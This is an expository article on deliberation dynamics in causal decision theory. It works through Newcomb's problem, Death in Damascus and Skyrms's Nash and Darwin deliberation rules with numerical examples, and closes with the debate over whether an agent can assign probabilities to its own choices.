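# Deliberation dynamics in causal decision theory

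## Causal decision theory when a choice is evidence about its own effects

Causal decision theory holds that a rational agent should choose the act it expects to bring about the best results, and should give no weight to what the act merely indicates about matters outside the agent's control. Usually the two considerations favor the same act. They can favor different acts when the agent's choice is evidence about something that affects how well the choice will turn out, such as a prediction somebody has already made about the agent, or the move of another person who thinks as the agent does. Such an agent can learn from its own deliberation. As it leans towards an act, it gains evidence about the prediction, and given that evidence the act may no longer look best.

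Deliberation dynamics is the study of the loop in which an agent evaluates its options, revises its forecast of what it will do, and evaluates again. The philosopher Brian Skyrms set out the approach in a 1982 article and developed it in his book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), where he also connected it with game theory.

### Two ways of averaging

A decision problem consists of acts, states of the world, and an outcome for each pairing of an act with a state. The agent has a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) in each state and assigns each outcome a utility (a number for how much it values that outcome). Decision theorists rate an act by averaging the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighting each by a probability, but they disagree about which probabilities to use.

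The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who argues himself out of studying. If he is going to pass the exam, he reasons, then studying is wasted effort; if he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too; so he may as well not study. His mistake is that he holds the chance of passing fixed, when studying would raise it. One repair is to weight each state by the agent's credence in it conditional on the act, written P(S | A), which is the credence in S and A together divided by the credence in A. The result is the act's evidential expected value:

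V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

The sum runs over the states, and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A when S holds. Somebody who picks the act with the highest V follows evidential decision theory.

Maximizing V leads the student to study. But conditional credences reflect all correlations, including those in which the act has no influence. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) illustrates the difference between evidence and influence with a watch. Learning that you own a Rolex rather than a Timex is good evidence that you are rich, since mostly rich people buy Rolexes, but buying one makes you poorer.

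Causal decision theorists therefore use another average, the causal expected utility:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

Here the weights are the agent's current unconditional credences, the same for every act. If anything could count as a state, this formula would repeat the student's mistake, so the definition of a state has to include the causal information. A state is a hypothesis about what is already fixed and about how outcomes depend on what the agent does. David Lewis, who proposed this version in *Causal decision theory* (1981), called this a dependency hypothesis. "I will pass" is not a state for the student, because it is partly up to him. "I will pass if I study and fail if I don't" is one, and so is "I will pass whatever I do". His decision tonight doesn't make either of these two states true, but the more credence he gives to the first, the better studying looks.

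The letters V and U come from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). They took V to measure how welcome an act would be as news and U to measure how well it serves the agent's goals. They calculated U a little differently from Lewis, using the agent's credence in conditionals of the form "if I were to do A, then S would hold" (an idea of Robert Stalnaker's), but the two calculations agree in Newcomb's problem.

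### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which U and V disagree. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the agent to take both.

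| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that utility is proportional to money and that the predictor is 90% reliable, meaning that, conditional on either act, the agent has credence 0.9 that the predictor predicted that act. A predictor could be right just as often without meeting this condition. Fusco quotes Stalnaker recalling that, when he first met the puzzle, he thought almost everyone would obviously take both boxes, so the predictor could say "two" every time and be right about 90% of the time. An agent who takes one box against such a predictor should still expect to find it empty, and U and V rank the two acts the same way.

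With reliability understood in the conditional sense, the evidential values are:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

For the causal values, let q be the agent's credence that she predicted one box:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000, whatever q is. A perfect predictor would increase the difference in V to $999,000 but leave the difference in U at $1,000.

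The U calculation depends on using the two possible predictions as the states. If the states were instead "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with credences of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula for U would give $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, the same figures as V. But these are not states in the required sense, because whether the prediction is right is partly up to the agent, who can falsify a prediction of one-boxing by taking both boxes.

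Many philosophers think that U gives the wrong answer here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their main reason is that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also grant that an agent who foresaw the problem would do well to train itself to one-box, while holding that once the money is or isn't in place, leaving the $1,000 gains nothing. That dispute is about whether to maximise U at all. Those who do want to maximise it face a further difficulty, because the credences in the formula can change while the agent is still deciding.

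### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem such changes are harmless, since taking both boxes has the higher expected utility at every value of q. Gibbard and Harper also discussed a case, based on an old tale, in which they matter a great deal. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The terrified man buys a camel and rides overnight to Aleppo, where Death knocks at his door the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was for Aleppo.

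Now suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, which Death wrote weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. If the book names the city where the man will be, he dies, and otherwise he lives. Nothing he does now can change the entry. Fusco assigns surviving a value of 10 and dying a value of 0 in either city, with nothing subtracted for the journey. Suppose also that the book is 90% reliable in the same sense as Newcomb's predictor, so conditional on his being in either city tomorrow, the man has credence 0.9 that the book names that city.

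The states are "the book names Damascus" and "the book names Aleppo". Going to Aleppo has value 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, so U(Aleppo) is 10 times his credence that the book names Damascus. Likewise, U(Damascus) is 10 times his credence that it names Aleppo. If he begins, as in Fusco's telling, with credence 0.6 that the book names Damascus, then U(Aleppo) is 6 and U(Damascus) is 4, so Aleppo is the better choice at that credence.

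But as he starts to expect that he will ride to Aleppo, he also grows more confident that the book names Aleppo, since it very probably names the city he will go to. Once his credence that it names Aleppo passes one half, he thinks Death is less likely to visit Damascus, and staying looks better. So he begins to lean toward staying. That in turn is evidence that the book names Damascus, and when enough of this evidence has built up, Aleppo looks safer again. Armendt (2019) points out in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that the only new information in a case like this can come from the deliberation itself.

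### How a leaning changes the sum

The formula for U contains no term for the man's act credences, that is, for his probabilities that he will end up doing one thing or the other. They matter because his credence in each state is itself an average over the acts he might do:

P(book names Aleppo) = P(book names Aleppo | Aleppo) × P(Aleppo) + P(book names Aleppo | Damascus) × P(Damascus)

The two conditional credences on the right, 0.9 and 0.1, express his opinion of the book, and a change of mind about where he is going gives him no reason to revise that opinion. So when his act credences shift, the whole adjustment falls on his credences in the states. (Philosophers call this way of passing a change along Jeffrey conditionalisation, after Richard Jeffrey.) Write a for his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book names Aleppo is then 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a,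 and therefore:

U(Aleppo) = 9 − 8a

U(Damascus) = 1 + 8a

| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Credence that the book names Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 0.4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |

He started in the second row. If he becomes certain he will choose Aleppo, he moves to the bottom row, where Damascus beats Aleppo by 9 to 1. If he becomes certain he will choose Damascus, he moves to the top row, where the values are reversed. V, by contrast, stays at 1 for both cities whichever way he leans, because his chance of surviving is 0.1 conditional on choosing either one. An evidential decision theorist with these conditional credences is therefore indifferent from the start.

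The same substitution works in Newcomb's problem. An agent who is sure that it will take one box has credence 0.9 that the million is there, and values one box at $900,000 and two at $901,000. If it is sure that it will take both, the values drop to $100,000 and $101,000. The agent therefore expects less money as it becomes more confident that it will take both boxes, but it never gains a reason to switch to one, because taking both is always worth $1,000 more. Fusco follows James Joyce in calling Newcomb's problem unusual because U depends on the act credences but the choice between the acts does not. In other problems, an inclination can also reinforce itself. If a predictor leaves money in whichever town she expects the agent to visit, going to a town looks better as the agent becomes more confident that it will go there.

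### Predictors, twins and other players

The same problem arises whenever an act is evidence about a state without influencing it, even if no one involved has uncanny powers like Death's. A common cause can produce this pattern. In medical versions of Newcomb's problem, a hidden condition causes both a tempting behaviour and an illness, so the behaviour is evidence of the illness but does not cause it.

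In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that Newcomb's problem needs only three things: an offer of $1,000, a possible million dollars that the agent's choice cannot affect, and a process that could have been used to predict the choice and whose outcome determines whether the million arrives. The process can run before, during or after the choice, and nobody has to treat its outcome as a prediction. For example, one could put a replica of the agent in a replica of its situation and see what the replica does. Lewis observed that the most readily available replica is another person in the same situation.

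That makes the Prisoner's Dilemma a Newcomb problem for each prisoner. In Lewis's version, the prisoners are separated, and each may take $1,000 or leave it. Each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Taking the thousand is better by $1,000 whatever the other does, yet both would be far richer if both left it than if both took it. For each prisoner, the other's choice is a state that his own choice cannot affect. If the two are psychological twins, one's leaving the thousand is strong evidence that the other leaves his, so V favours leaving it, while U still favours taking it by $1,000.

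The replica needn't closely resemble the agent. Lewis calculated that U and V rank the two acts in opposite order when the replica's reliability, averaged over the acts, exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the thousand to the million. This threshold is 0.5005, barely above chance.

An ordinary opponent in a game can create the same dependence if each player thinks the other reasons in a similar way. Instead of the appointment book, the fugitive might face a human pursuer who has to pick a city himself and tends to think as the fugitive does. If the fugitive again has credence 0.9 that they will pick the same city, his calculations give the same results as before. But this case is more complicated, because the pursuer may also be deliberating and trying to predict the fugitive's choice.

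Armendt argues that the man in Damascus can't always act on his first calculation, because a rational choice should rest on all the relevant beliefs the agent has when making it. By the time the man is ready to leave, he may no longer have the credences that made Aleppo worth 6, so he has to evaluate his options again with his current ones. This leaves open whether his repeated self-prediction ever settles on an act and, if it does, whether he should follow it.

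## How act credences change during deliberation

When the man in Damascus recalculates, the result depends on how much his last evaluation changed his credences about what he will do. Once staying looks safer, a small shift towards staying leaves it looking safer, but a large one makes Aleppo look safer again. To work out where his deliberation ends, we need a rule for revising his act credences and a way to update his credences about the appointment book after each revision.

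The model in Skyrms's book supplies both. In *Dynamic Deliberation*, Harper (1993) traces it to Skyrms's 1982 article, which contrasts deliberation that uses V with deliberation that uses U. In the causal version, the agent starts with a state of indecision (its act credences, which sum to 1) and a credence in each state of the world. It then goes through rounds of the following kind.

1. The agent computes U(A) for every act from its current credences in the states.
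2. It computes the status quo value, SQ = Σ p(A) × U(A), where p(A) is its act credence for A.
3. It revises its act credences, moving towards acts whose U is above SQ.
4. It revises its credence in each state to P(S) = Σ P(S | A) × p(A), using the new act credences and the old conditional credences.
5. It goes back to the first step, and stops when a round changes nothing.

In *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, a set of lecture slides on the book, Pacuit (2012) explains the status quo value (SQ) through what Skyrms calls the default mixed act. If the agent had to choose now, it would do each act with a probability equal to its current credence that it will do that act. SQ is the value the agent expects in that case. A man with credence 0.8 that he will go to Aleppo values Aleppo at 2.6 and Damascus at 7.4, so his SQ is 0.8 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 7.4 = 3.56.

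Pacuit gives Skyrms's reason for not simply choosing the act with the highest U after the first step. An agent would be incoherent to stop deliberating if it thinks there is any chance that feedback from its deliberation will lead it to a different decision. The present values are its best guess at the final ones, so they give it a reason to lean toward that act but not yet to perform it.

### Rules that seek the good

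Skyrms places two conditions on the revision in the third step. The agent may raise its credence in an act only if that act's U is greater than SQ, and if there are any such acts, it must raise their total credence. Skyrms says that a rule that meets both conditions "seeks the good."

All rules that seek the good stop changing the act credences at the same states of indecision, those in which no act is better than the status quo. If some act is better, the second condition requires the credences to change. If none is, the first condition prevents any credence from rising, and since the credences sum to 1, none can fall either. These states are the deliberational equilibria.

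The conditions fix the direction of a revision but barely constrain its size. They even allow the agent to jump straight to certainty of the act that currently looks best. A man in Damascus who did this, starting at 0.8, would become certain of staying, then (with Aleppo ahead by 9 to 1) certain of going, then certain of staying again, and so on for as long as he kept thinking. So even when an equilibrium exists, an agent who seeks the good in every round may never reach it.

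### The Nash rule

Skyrms mostly worked with two particular rules. Harper notes that the first comes from a construction that the mathematician John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. It starts from the amount by which each act beats the status quo, which Skyrms calls the act's covetability:

c(A) = max(U(A) − SQ, 0)

new p(A) = (k × p(A) + c(A)) / (k + Σ c)

The sum Σ c runs over all the acts, and k is a positive number that Skyrms calls the index of caution. The agent multiplies each act's old credence by k, adds a bonus if the act is better than the status quo, and then divides so that the new credences sum to 1. With a large k, the bonuses have little effect and the credences change slowly. As k approaches zero, an agent with two acts becomes almost certain of the better one in one step. *Deliberation Dynamics*, an online simulator of Skyrms's model, uses this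 rule.

In Death in Damascus, write x for the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Then U(Aleppo) = 9 − 8x and U(Damascus) = 1 + 8x, as before, and SQ works out at 1 + 16x − 16x². When x is above one half, only Damascus beats the status quo, by

c(Damascus) = 8x(2x − 1)

and the rule becomes

new x = kx / (k + 8x(2x − 1))

When the man's credence in Aleppo is x = 0.8, the covetability of Damascus is 3.84. With k = 1, his new credence in Aleppo is 0.8/4.84, or about 0.17. Aleppo then looks far better, and in the next round his credence in it rises to 0.85. With k = 10, his credence falls only to 8/13.84, or about 0.58, in the first round and to 0.54 in the second.

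### The Darwin rule

The other rule multiplies each act credence by the ratio of the act's value to the status quo value:

new p(A) = p(A) × U(A) / SQ

Harper attributes this rule to the evolutionary game theory of the biologist John Maynard Smith, in which a type's share of a population grows in proportion to how well the type does compared with the average. In deliberation, the types are the acts. The rule needs a scale on which no outcome has negative utility, since otherwise a credence could become negative. The worst outcome is usually set at zero.

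Skyrms also connects the Darwin rule with Bayes' theorem by treating the result of the agent's latest calculation as evidence, e. The agent should then multiply its credence in each act A by P(e | A), the probability of getting this result if it finally does A, and rescale. An agent that expects to end up doing something good should think A more likely to get a high value if A is the act it will end up doing. If P(e | A) is proportional to U(A), Bayes' theorem gives exactly the Darwin rule.

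This is closer to an analogy than to a derivation because, as Pacuit points out, these deliberators have no actual proposition e and no prior opinion about how probable e is given each act. Skyrms himself, in a passage that Harper quotes, calls the matter delicate because "it is computation, not perception, that generates the new information".

The two rules also differ in how they treat bad acts. Suppose three acts are worth 10, 4 and 1, and the agent gives each a credence of one third, so SQ is 5. Under the Nash rule with k = 10, the credences become 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22. The acts worth 4 and 1 both have zero covetability, so the rule treats them alike. Under the Darwin rule, the credences become 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07.

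The two rules also treat acts with zero credence differently. The Darwin rule multiplies credences, so an act that starts at zero stays there, and a Darwin deliberator who begins certain of one act stays certain of it, however bad it is. Strictly, then, the Darwin rule seeks the good only while every act has some positive credence. A Nash deliberator in the same position will give positive credence to an act it had ruled out, provided the act beats the status quo. Skyrms sees this as a departure from Bayesian reasoning, because he thinks an agent who is absolutely sure that it won't do something should ignore that act in its deliberation.

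Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, also gives a betting argument against letting credences rise from zero. If an agent has zero credence in an event, its fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens is zero. A bettor can take that bet for nothing, wait until the agent's credence has risen, and sell the bet back at a sure profit. The argument does not affect an agent who starts with positive credence in every act.

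### Overshooting in Damascus

The table follows the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, starting from 0.8.

| Round | Nash rule, k = 1 | Nash rule, k = 10 | Darwin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.165 | 0.578 | 0.584 |
| 2 | 0.847 | 0.539 | 0.517 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 0.522 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 0.853 | 0.512 | 0.501 |
| 5 | 0.147 | 0.507 | 0.500 |

His credence approaches one half, where both cities are worth 5, with k = 10 and also under the Darwin rule. With k = 1, one half is still an equilibrium, but his credence doesn't approach it. Instead, its swings widen slightly and then level off, until it alternates between about 0.854 and 0.146.

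A short calculation shows where the change comes. Suppose x is slightly above one half, so that x = ½ + d for some small d. The covetability of Damascus is then 8(½ + d)(2d), which is about 8d. Putting this into the Nash rule gives

new x ≈ k(½ + d) / (k + 8d) ≈ ½ + (1 − 4/k) × d

The same holds just below one half, by symmetry. Near the equilibrium, each round therefore multiplies the man's distance from it by about 1 − 4/k. When k is 10, the factor is 0.6, so he covers two fifths of the remaining distance each round. When k is 3, the factor is −1/3, so he crosses one half each round and ends up a third as far from it. When k is 1, the factor is −3, so a small departure from one half triples and switches sides.

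His distance from one half shrinks by a constant factor only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires k to be greater than 2. He then converges to one half from every starting point. If k is less than 2, he stays at one half only if he starts there or lands on it exactly.

The threshold of 2 is a standard of caution only for the utilities in this problem, because covetability is a difference in utility and its size depends on the units. If surviving were worth 1 rather than 10, with dying still at 0, the threshold would be 0.2. So a man with k = 1 moves too far in this problem, but that value of k doesn't make him reckless in general.

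Large steps cause the swings, and there is more than one way to remove them. Armendt observes that the agent will converge if the effect of each round on their credences diminishes over time. Suppose the man starts with k = 1 and raises it by 1 each round. His credence in Aleppo then swings twice while k is small before settling, going from 0.80 to 0.17, 0.74, 0.38, 0.52 and 0.504.

### Deliberation in continuous time

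The more thorough remedy is to let the credences change continuously. One can obtain a continuous Nash rule by making k very large and letting each round take a time of 1/k:

rate of change of p(A) = c(A) − p(A) × Σ c

For the Darwin rule, the change that a whole round would have made becomes a rate:

rate of change of p(A) = p(A) × (U(A) − SQ) / SQ

In both cases the man's credence in Aleppo rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above. The rate of change approaches zero as his credence nears one half, and his credence can't cross from one side to the other without passing through one half, where he has no reason to change it. So it never overshoots, whatever the units. Armendt says that every continuous rule that seeks the good is sure to converge in this problem, without the familiar oscillations. The argument doesn't extend to problems with three or more acts, because credences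 can then circle an equilibrium instead of converging to it.

For two acts, the exact formula matters very little. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, uses only what he calls Skyrms' law of motion, under which the credence in an act rises when that act has the higher expected value, falls when it has the lower, and does not change when the two are equal. He states the law for V because his subject is evidential deliberation, but it works equally well for U. In Death in Damascus, the law implies that the man's credence in each act ends at one half, and leaves open only how long this takes.

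Real reasoning comes in steps, and these can be large, as when someone settles on Aleppo and drops the other option entirely. But the resulting swings in his act credences don't help him. Each large step relies on an evaluation that the step itself makes out of date, so someone who noticed this would have a reason to take smaller steps.

### When one city costs more to reach

The equilibrium at one half comes from the symmetry of the example. Armendt mentions a variant, which he credits to Reed Richter, in which the man has some incentive not to travel. Suppose the ride to Aleppo costs him 1, whether or not Death is waiting there. Then

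U(Aleppo) = 8 − 8x

U(Damascus) = 1 + 8x

The two are equal when 16x = 7, so the new equilibrium is x = 7/16, or about 0.44. At that point his credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.8 × 7/16 = 0.45, and both cities are worth 4.5. (To use the Darwin rule here, one first has to add 1 to every outcome, because riding to Aleppo and dying there is now worth −1.)

A small shift is enough to reach equilibrium, even though the man's only reason to travel is the chance of escaping Death. As he leans towards staying, he becomes more confident that the book names Damascus, and staying loses value. His credences settle when the extra danger in Damascus cancels the cost of the ride. If the ride costs t, his equilibrium credence in going is (8 − t)/16, so even a cost of 4 leaves him with credence 1/4 in going. He becomes certain that he will stay only if the cost is 8 or more.

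At a mixed equilibrium, the acts with positive credence are equally attractive. An act's equilibrium credence is the credence the agent must have in it for this equality to hold, so it doesn't measure how attractive the act is.

Another of Armendt's variants makes the book more reliable about one city than the other. The man's credence that the book names the city he is in is still 0.9 conditional on his being in Aleppo, but only 0.7 conditional on his being in Damascus. With no cost of travel, the two cities have equal expected utility when he gives equal credence to the two possible entries. If x is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x), which equals one half when x is 1/3. At this equilibrium he leans away from Aleppo, where Death is better informed, although he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city.

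Skyrms's own example of this kind, the Mean Demon, has unequal penalties. A demon who is never wrong has predicted which of two acts the agent will do. If the prediction is right, the agent loses 50 for the first act and 100 for the second, and nothing if it is wrong. If y is the agent's credence that it will do the first act, then U is −50y for the first act and −100(1 − y) for the second, and the two are equal at y = 2/3.

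### Newcomb's problem, quickly and slowly

Whatever the prediction, two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so the agent's credence in two-boxing never falls during deliberation. Suppose the agent starts with credence one half in each act, faces the same 90% reliable predictor as before, and values each dollar at one unit of utility.

Let r be the agent's credence that it will take one box. Two-boxing beats the status quo by 1,000r, and the Nash rule gives

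new r = kr / (k + 1,000r)

So 1/r grows by 1,000/k in every round. With k = 1, it goes from 2 to 1,002 in the first round, which makes the agent 99.9% confident that it will take both boxes. After ten rounds its confidence is 99.99%.

Under the Darwin rule, each round multiplies the ratio of the agent's credence in taking both boxes to its credence in taking one by U(two boxes)/U(one box). This factor starts at 501,000/500,000, or 1.002, so the first round moves the agent's credence in taking both boxes from 0.5 to 0.5005. After a hundred rounds, that credence is about 0.55. It takes about a thousand rounds to reach 0.99 and about 1,250 to reach 0.999, which the Nash deliberator reached after one round.

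Both rules have the same limit because both seek the good. Two-boxing beats the status quo as long as the agent has any credence in one-boxing, so every round raises the credence in two-boxing. That credence can't exceed 1, so it must approach some limit. Since both rules are continuous, the limit must be a credence that the rule leaves unchanged, and the only such credence above the agent's starting point is 1.

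The speeds differ because the Nash rule compares the difference in utility between the acts with k, and $1,000 is large compared with 1. The Darwin rule uses the ratio of the acts' values, which is close to 1 because $1,000 is a small fraction of half a million. The Darwin deliberator speeds up slightly as it becomes more confident that the opaque box is empty, because this lowers both values and makes the $1,000 a larger fraction of them, but the factor never exceeds 1.01.

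Nash deliberators are not quicker in general. If the unit of utility were a million dollars and k were still 1, 1/r would grow by only 0.001 a round, and the Nash deliberator would need 98,000 rounds to reach 0.99. The Darwin deliberator would take as long as before, because its rule uses a ratio of utilities and the change of unit cancels out. Its speed does depend on how much money it expects to get either way. Without the opaque box, if the agent chose between $1,000 and nothing, the Darwin rule would take it from one half to certainty in one round.

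That dependence seems hard to justify as rational deliberation. The agent believes that the million is beyond its influence and has no bearing on which act is better, yet the mere possibility of the million makes it deliberate for a thousand rounds. Harper raises a similar objection using a game in which one player's move is already certain, so the other player's two acts are worth a fixed 1 and 0.5. Under the Darwin rule, the second player's credence in the better act rises from 0.5 to 0.667, 0.8 and 0.889, and is still only about 0.995 after eight rounds. Skyrms justified the extra rounds by the information they bring, but here they bring none, so Harper concludes that the rule needs a shortcut for such cases.

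The same answer works for Newcomb's problem. The agent gains information from further rounds of deliberation, since it becomes steadily more confident that the opaque box is empty. But an agent who sees that two-boxing is better at every credence knows that this information won't change its choice, so it has no reason to keep deliberating.

The two conditions do not guarantee that the agent will expect more at the end of deliberation than at the beginning, though the name "seeking the good" may suggest otherwise. In the slow version, the agent's status quo value falls from $500,500 to $101,000 as it grows surer that it will take both boxes. When the man in Damascus starts at 0.8, however, his status quo value rises from 3.56 to 5.

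### What the model assumes

Throughout these calculations, the agent knows its own utilities, and they don't change. The man learns nothing about how much he values his life by deliberating. He also knows his own credences well enough to calculate with them, and he gets no outside information while he is thinking.

Deliberation is also assumed to use no time or other resources. Skyrms qualifies his account with the phrase "processing costs permitting", and Huttegger defends the idealisation on the grounds that the aim is to study the best version of a decision theory, not to design one for people with limited time. There is some theoretical support for continuing to deliberate under this assumption. According to Harper, Skyrms generalised the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that an agent who can get free information before choosing never expects to do worse by getting it first. The support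 is weaker when deliberation does use resources, and Armendt points out that an agent may then rationally act before it reaches an equilibrium.

The fourth step holds the conditional credences P(S | A) fixed. Skyrms infers in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that the agent's final beliefs therefore don't depend on the path his deliberation took. If the man ends up certain that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that the book names Aleppo is 0.9, the same as if he had supposed at the outset that he would go. This needn't hold for agents whose conditional credences drift during deliberation, whom Skyrms also considers.

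Fixed conditional credences are a reasonable assumption when a predictor has already made her prediction, but much less so when an opponent is still deliberating. Harper tests this in a game where both players follow the Darwin rule and each works through the other's calculation to predict its choice. Between two rounds, one player's credence that it will defy a threat rises from 0.545 to 0.624, while its credence that its opponent will back down rises from 0.692 to 0.782. For fixed conditional credences to produce this change, the player's credence that the opponent backs down, given that it defies the threat, would have to be 1.2. Since credences cannot exceed 1, something other than the player's changing credence about its own act must be affecting its forecast of the opponent.

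The third step depends on the agent believing that it will act on its final evaluation. Suppose the man knows that he freezes when frightened and will still be in Damascus tomorrow whatever he concludes tonight. Finding that Aleppo looks better then gives him no reason to expect to go there, so the loop stops in its first round.

Even a man who trusts himself to follow his conclusions must also assume that the values he has just calculated are his best guide to the final ones. This assumption is harmless in Newcomb's problem, where the ranking never changes. It is harder to accept in Damascus, because after a few rounds with k = 1 the man has good reason to expect that the city now in the lead will soon fall behind. A rule based only on the present values makes no use of what he has learned. He could instead skip the rounds and work out the equilibrium directly, using the algebra above.

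At every step, the man has a credence, such as 0.8, about a choice he is still making. Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have such a credence.

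## Whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own choices

Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to assume that a person has subjective probabilities for things under his own control. Isaac Levi gave this view its slogan and defended it in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007). On this view, the man in Damascus may have a credence about where a stranger will be tomorrow, or about which city he will choose on some later trip. But while he is choosing between Damascus and Aleppo, he should have no credence that he will go to Aleppo. If so, Skyrms's model has no act credences to revise and so cannot start.

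The view that a deliberating agent cannot assign probabilities to her own choices is not the obvious one, so its defenders need an argument. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, considers a diner who is choosing between red and white wine. She is uncertain what she will choose, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. While deliberating, she can also judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to have either than a shot of petrol.

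### Betting on one's own act

Decision theorists often identify a credence with a betting rate. If your credence that it will rain is 0.7, then 70 cents is the most you would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Spohn and Levi both argue that this breaks down when the ticket is on the buyer's own act:

1. An agent's credence in a proposition is its betting rate, the highest price it would pay for a bet on the proposition, as a fraction of the prize.
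2. A deliberating agent controls which act it does. If somebody offers it a bet on one of its acts, it can combine any act with taking or refusing the bet.
3. It will choose the combination with the best total result. Which one that is depends on the price, the prize and the values of the acts, but not on how likely the agent thought each act was.
4. So the bets it accepts don't measure any uncertainty about what it will do, and it has no credence of that kind.

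Suppose red wine is worth 10 to the diner and white wine is worth 4. Before she orders, someone offers her a ticket that pays out if she chooses white. She can take the ticket and drink white, or refuse it and drink red.

| Ticket on white | Price as a fraction of the prize | White with the ticket | Red without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 3, pays 8 | 0.375 | 9 | 10 |
| Costs 3, pays 10 | 0.30 | 11 | 10 |
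| Costs 93, pays 100 | 0.93 | 11 | 10 |

She refuses the ticket that pays 8 but would buy either of the others and drink white. If these decisions measured her credence in choosing white, refusing at a rate of 0.375 would mean that her credence was at most 0.375, and buying at 0.93 would mean that it was at least 0.93. She decides by whether the profit exceeds 6, the amount by which she prefers red. As Rabinowicz (2002) summarises the argument in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, her willingness to bet depends on her net gain and on how much she already likes the option, not on the odds.

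Levi considers a bet on the act the agent prefers. A ticket on red costs 0.95 and pays 1 if the diner drinks red. She can buy it, drink red and end up with 10.05 instead of 10. She would profit at any price below 1, so her betting rate for red is 1, even if she was wavering a moment earlier. Levi infers that if her betting rate is her credence, she must be certain that she will choose red.

Most critics deny that credences are the same as betting rates. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, quote Rabinowicz's reply that when the offer of a bet affects the probability of the event, betting dispositions no longer reveal that probability. The agent may still have a credence. Hájek gives an example that does not involve choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie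 awake worrying about it.

Rabinowicz also objected that an agent might refuse the ticket because he doubts that he will do the act after buying it. Levi replies that this is a different case. If "buy the ticket and drink red" is one of the diner's options, she believes that choosing it will lead to her doing it, so she has no such doubt. Levi seems right about this, but his reply also explains why the bet doesn't measure how confident she was beforehand that she would choose red. She will pay 0.95 because she controls which wine she drinks.

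The mismatch is clearest when she likes the two wines equally. She will then pay up to 1 for a ticket on red if it is the only ticket on offer, and the same for a ticket on white, but she can't have credence 1 in both. When Rabinowicz pressed this problem, Levi agreed that such credences would be absurd. He answered that in a tie her preferences fix a betting rate only for the claim that she will choose one of the tied acts. Yet she would still buy either ticket at 0.95 if it were offered alone, so the prices she would pay can't be her credences.

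Levi says he always meant his conclusion to depend on the assumption that credences and betting rates coincide. He allows that an agent could coherently have act credences that it doesn't use for betting or for calculating expected values, but he thinks they would be useless in deliberation. The betting argument therefore shows that one can't measure act credences with bets in the usual way, but it doesn't show that agents lack them.

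### Whether an act foreseen with certainty is still a choice

In a separate argument, Levi holds that an agent deliberating among several acts must regard each as a serious possibility, meaning that the act is compatible with everything the agent fully believes. If the diner is certain that she will choose red, choosing white is incompatible with her beliefs, so by Levi's principle white is no longer an option and she has nothing left to decide.

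Levi extends this problem from unusually confident diners to all agents with act credences by combining it with his conclusion about betting, that any such agent is certain it will choose one of its best acts. Inferior acts would then never be options, and a rule such as "maximise U" would never rule anything out. Levi doesn't think this is contradictory, but he calls it "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". He avoids it by denying that deliberating agents should have act credences of the kind that determine expected values.

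Hájek challenges several steps. A rational agent needn't be certain that it is rational, since its evidence rarely establishes this and it might choose irrationally when the time comes. Even an agent who is certain that it will choose rationally may have to work out which act is rational, and until it does, the inferior acts remain serious possibilities. An option, in the ordinary sense, is something the agent is able to do, and the diner is able to order white wine even if she is certain that she won't.

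Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026) develops the distinction between an outcome that is certain and one that is impervious to the agent's decisions. Either can be true of an outcome without the other. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a terminal illness that no decision of hers can alter. The outcome is uncertain, but it would be pointless for her to deliberate about whether to get the illness. An outcome can also be certain and still depend on an agent's decision, if she is certain how she will decide.

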